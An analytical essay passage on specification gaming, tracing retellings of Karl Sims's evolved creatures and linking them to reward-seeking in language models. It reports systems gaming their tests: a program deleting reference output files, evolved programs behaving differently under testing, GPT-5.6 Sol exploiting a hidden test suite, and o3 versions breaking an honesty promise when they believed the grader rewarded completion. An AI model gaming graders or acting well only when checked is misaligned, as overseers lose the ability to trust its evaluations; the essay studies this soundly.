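While Taylor and Massey were rebuilding Sims's system, people outside the field had begun to retell the story of his creatures. In 1999 the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles, in *The Power of Simulation*, asked why people who watch Sims's film cheer for the blocks and credit them with motives. She argued that although the creatures may have no intentions, the programmer does, and his intentions affect nearly everything the viewer sees. Those intentions are only implicit in the fitness function but "become explicit when he intervenes", as Sims did to stop creatures from winning in ways he found inelegant.

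Sims wanted creatures to move under their own power. The speed score left this out, and in the case of the toppling towers, the settling phase made it explicit. Alignment researchers later used the story to make nearly the same point, but Hayles was writing about how people make sense of simulations and drew no warning from the story.

The story then appeared on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and the risks of AI, in Stuart Armstrong's thread *Examples of AI’s behaving badly*, started some time before 2018. A commenter quoted Sims's sentence about falling and added, from memory, that the winners in the first version of the software grew very tall and fell "towards the target". Sims scored his walkers on speed and gave them no target, so the commenter may have confused them with the creatures that fell on the cube. When another reader questioned the name Sims, the reply cited Hayles.

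Readers of the thread questioned some of the other stories. One wondered whether the famous tale of a neural network that learned to recognise cloudy weather instead of tanks was an urban legend. Another looked into a report that the AI in the video game Elite Dangerous had invented superweapons, and found a post in which a programmer explained that the cause was a networking bug in his code. The commenter saw no sign that the AI had learned anything.

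### From anecdotes to a list

Lehman and colleagues collected anecdotes from the people who had run the experiments by sending a call to mailing lists on digital evolution. They chose 32 from the submissions. Everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author, including Sims. Until then researchers had mostly passed these stories on by word of mouth, and the organisers wanted a fact-checked version before more were garbled or lost.

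*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* mainly aimed to show that evolution inside a computer can be as inventive as evolution in nature. It also compared its anecdotes to stories about a genie who grants the letter of a wish, and to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people are under pressure to optimise it. When Armstrong shared the anecdotes on LessWrong in *The many ways AIs behave badly*, he stressed instead that existing agents already misbehaved in these ways, so this was no longer a theoretical argument about some future superintelligence.

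Janelle Shane retold the stories for a general audience in *When algorithms surprise us* (2018), on her blog AI Weirdness. She didn't name Sims, and she attributed the falling, the twitching and the self-hitting to separate simulations, so her readers couldn't tell that all three came from one project. She also attributed the twitching to rounding errors, whereas Lehman and colleagues attribute it to integration errors, which would remain even if the computer stored every number exactly. In the Gizmodo interview *What Makes AI So Weird, Good, and Evil* (2019), Shane generalized from the toppling tower to machine learning algorithms, saying that falling over is "their favorite thing to do" if you let them.

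In April 2018, Victoria Krakovna, first author of DeepMind's post on specification gaming, published a list of 30 examples of specification gaming taken from several existing collections. Her announcement, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, asked readers to submit more behaviours that were clearly hacks and not just poor solutions, though she admitted the category was "somewhat vague". Writers were still linking to the announcement in July 2026.

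An undated copy of the list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62 entries. The newest work it cites is from 2021, so the copy was made that year or later, and the live list may have grown since. Falling, clapping and twitching have separate entries.

Krakovna and colleagues counted around 60 examples of specification gaming in their April 2020 DeepMind post. They didn't discuss Sims's creatures, and their example of a physics exploit was a more recent simulated robot that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They also argued for taking such cases seriously. A very good learning algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss, so stating the task correctly can matter more as algorithms improve.

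### What the records support

The entries for falling, clapping and twitching all cite Sims's SIGGRAPH paper as the original source. They link to the correct paper but give it the title of his film, *Evolved Virtual Creatures*. The paper contains one remark about falling and a general warning about bugs. Neither it nor Sims's other 1994 paper, on the cube contest, describes clapping or twitching.

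| Behaviour | 1994 papers | 1999 essay | 2018 collection | Copy of the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling to gain speed on land | One remark on preventing it | Absent | Tall, rigid creatures, some of which somersaulted | Own entry |
| Falling on the cube | Two precautions against it | Very tall creatures that won this way | Absent | Absent |
| Hitting themselves | Absent | Creatures that moved by striking themselves with paddles | Jumpers that knocked two corners together | Own entry, as "clapping" |
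| Twitching | Absent | Absent | Swimmers that twitched small parts | Own entry |

The falling story has the best support. Sims mentioned the problem and the fix at the time, and the 2018 account adds the creatures' shape, the somersaults and a link to a video. The evidence for the twitching story comes almost entirely from the 2018 account, written 24 years after the event. Sims's warning about energy leaks is consistent with that story, as is the better integration method he was using by the time he published, but he doesn't mention a twitching swimmer in connection with either.

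Hayles described something like the self-hitting creatures 19 years before Lehman and colleagues did, so the story isn't a late embellishment. But her creatures used paddles to move along, and she blamed an error in how the simulation conserved momentum. In the 2018 account, the creatures flew into the air because of an error in the collision code. These could be two different bugs or two descriptions of the same bug. Hayles's notes cite the film, the SIGGRAPH paper and an unpublished manuscript of the contest paper. She also thanks Nicholas Gessler, who showed her the tape, for many of the essay's ideas, so she may have heard about the paddles in conversation. The word "clapping" probably comes from Shane, who titled her version "Clap to fly" and shares the credit for that entry.

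Hayles isn't reliable on every detail. She writes that Sims limited how tall the creatures could get, but his papers describe only a starting position that put taller creatures further back. The 2018 collection is the best source to cite for the exploits because Sims co-authored it. Even that collection doesn't report how many runs went wrong, how tall the towers grew or how fast the twitching swimmers moved.

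### Physics bugs and badly stated goals

Lehman and colleagues classify the falling creatures under "misspecified fitness functions" and the twitching and self-hitting ones under "unintended debugging". Krakovna lists all three as specification gaming. One could object that Sims stated his goal for the swimmers well enough but had a faulty simulator.

Krakovna and colleagues count the environment as part of the specification, and they reply that a simulator bug matters because it makes one of the designers' assumptions false. They give the example of a traffic-optimising system whose designers assume, perhaps without thinking about it, that the routing infrastructure has no security holes. A sufficiently clever agent could find any that exist.

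The two categories are hard to keep apart. Lehman and colleagues describe GenProg, which repairs programs by evolving them. In one experiment, it scored each candidate by comparing the candidate's output with the correct output, which was stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and the test then gave perfect scores to it and all its peers. Lehman and colleagues count this as a misspecified fitness function, but a programmer could just as well call it a bug in the test.

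I think the broad definition is defensible, but it has a cost.

If the environment is part of the specification, almost any unwanted high score counts as specification gaming, and researchers can no longer tell from the label whether to rewrite the score or fix the code. The falling creatures better illustrate how hard it is to state a goal, while the twitching ones show what can happen when an optimiser runs inside flawed software, as AI agents that write code also do. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a recent case from the evaluation group METR. During tests before its release, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol packaged exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite.

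### How often it happens

Krakovna's list and the "greatest hits" of Lehman and colleagues both leave out uneventful runs, so we can't use either to estimate what share of experiments go wrong.

The two collections also overlap. Of the 62 entries in the copy of the list, 14 name the 2018 collection as their source or credit it, and three of those come from Sims's project. The list can also include good stories that don't meet its criteria. The copy still has the Elite Dangerous superweapons, credited to Armstrong's thread, even though a commenter there had traced them to a networking bug.

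None of this matters if the claim is only that specification gaming happens, since one well-documented case is enough to show that. A commenter on Krakovna's announcement valued the examples as a "proof of concept". Lehman and colleagues go a little further, saying that a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they selected is likely the most common way digital evolution surprises its practitioners. But this is an impression from people who know the field, and it concerns the share of surprises, not the share of experiments.

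Researchers studying language models can at least count successes and failures over a fixed set of tests. Højmark and colleagues found that two versions of OpenAI's o3 model took final actions aimed at the grader, the automated process that scores a model's outputs, in 39–42% of transcripts. They built the tests to bring out this behaviour, so the rate doesn't measure how often the models would do this in ordinary use.

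### Whether the cheats were too easy to catch

Anyone watching Sims's towers could see that they were falling over, not walking, and he stopped them with one change to the test. The example looks reassuring because it suggests that a designer can watch the winning creature, spot the trick and fix the test.

Part of the reply is that loopholes look more obvious afterwards, which is why Lehman and colleagues warn readers about hindsight bias. Krčah's failed repair of his jumping score shows that an experimenter can know about one loophole and still open another. Krakovna and colleagues point to how many ways agents have gamed their objectives. A designer can patch each one once it is known, but that doesn't help much with the next.

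The 2018 collection also includes cases that were much harder to spot than a creature that isn't really walking. Marc Schoenauer used evolution to infer the layout of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions. The winning layouts scored very well on a standard geological measure, but it took an expert to recognize them as absurd piles of polyhedral rocks.

Charles Ofria was studying self-copying computer programs and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, he paused the system, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying rates held steady for a while and then began to rise again. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs.

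Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the normal one. This helped, but programs evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that did such a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could copy itself faster once it was back in the population. He finally succeeded by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing any program that would have outpaced its ancestors.

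The objection is right about Sims's creatures, which are poor evidence that gaming is hard to detect. Ofria's programs, which were under the same kind of blind selection, are much better evidence.

### Creatures that had no idea of their score

A creature that evolved to topple over never received its score, which only determined whether it had offspring. Comparing such creatures to an AI system that can reason about how its developers will grade it may therefore seem misleading. Yet retellings often say that the creatures "learned" to cheat or "figured out" a bug, and even Sims wrote of creatures discovering and exploiting errors.

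The definition of specification gaming doesn't require knowledge of the score, so the creatures qualify even though they had none. Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, distinguish reward-seeking from reliably earning high reward, which a model can do without any concept of reward. They call a model reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents the grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

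Ordinary tests can't easily separate a reward-seeking model from one that does what its developers intend, because the two behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark and colleagues therefore gave two copies of the same model opposite beliefs. They trained each copy further on invented articles, memos and other documents, about 4,600 for each party whose wishes they described. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred some behaviour f and another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the two. The researchers then measured how often each copy did f:

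gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f) − (rate of f when the grader prefers the opposite)

A large positive gap means the model sides with the grader, and a negative gap means it sides with the other party. The researchers didn't state the preferences in the prompt, though that would have been simpler, because a capable model might have disbelieved them or recognised a test. To check the method, they trained models to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps correctly indicated which of these each model had been trained to please.

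In one experiment, a model had to choose between keeping an explicit promise of honesty and breaking it to complete a coding task. The researchers used versions of o3 saved early and late in a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
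|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents. Most of the change therefore came from the copy that learned that the grader rewards honesty, which suggests that its good behaviour depended on what it thought would earn reward. The early version's results are harder to interpret, because both sets of documents cut its rate well below its starting level. Højmark and colleagues suspect the documents made honesty more prominent in general. They limit their claims to the kinds of tasks they tested, and can't rule out that an unnoticed difference between the documents favoured one party.

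The same experiment on a toppling tower would give a gap of zero, because its controller could not hold a belief about the fitness function. If Sims had reversed the score halfway through a test, the tower would have kept falling the same way.

After Sims added a settling phase, bodies that depended on their initial fall no longer scored well. Developers can also correct a grader and retrain a model, but Højmark and colleagues warn that a reward-seeking model may change only its beliefs about what earns reward in that setting. It would then behave well where it expects the corrected grader, but might not elsewhere.

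Reward hacking may also spread from one task to another, which Sims's exploits could not do. A tower that evolved to fall over was no better prepared to exploit a bug in the simulated water. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. It shifted towards the grader's preferences by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model, even though those preferences were unrelated to the cheating.

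The pressure towards whatever the score rewards does carry over from Sims's creatures, and it works even if the thing being scored understands nothing. That pressure alone was enough for Ofria's programs to evolve to behave differently when he was testing them, though they understood their score no better than Sims's towers did.
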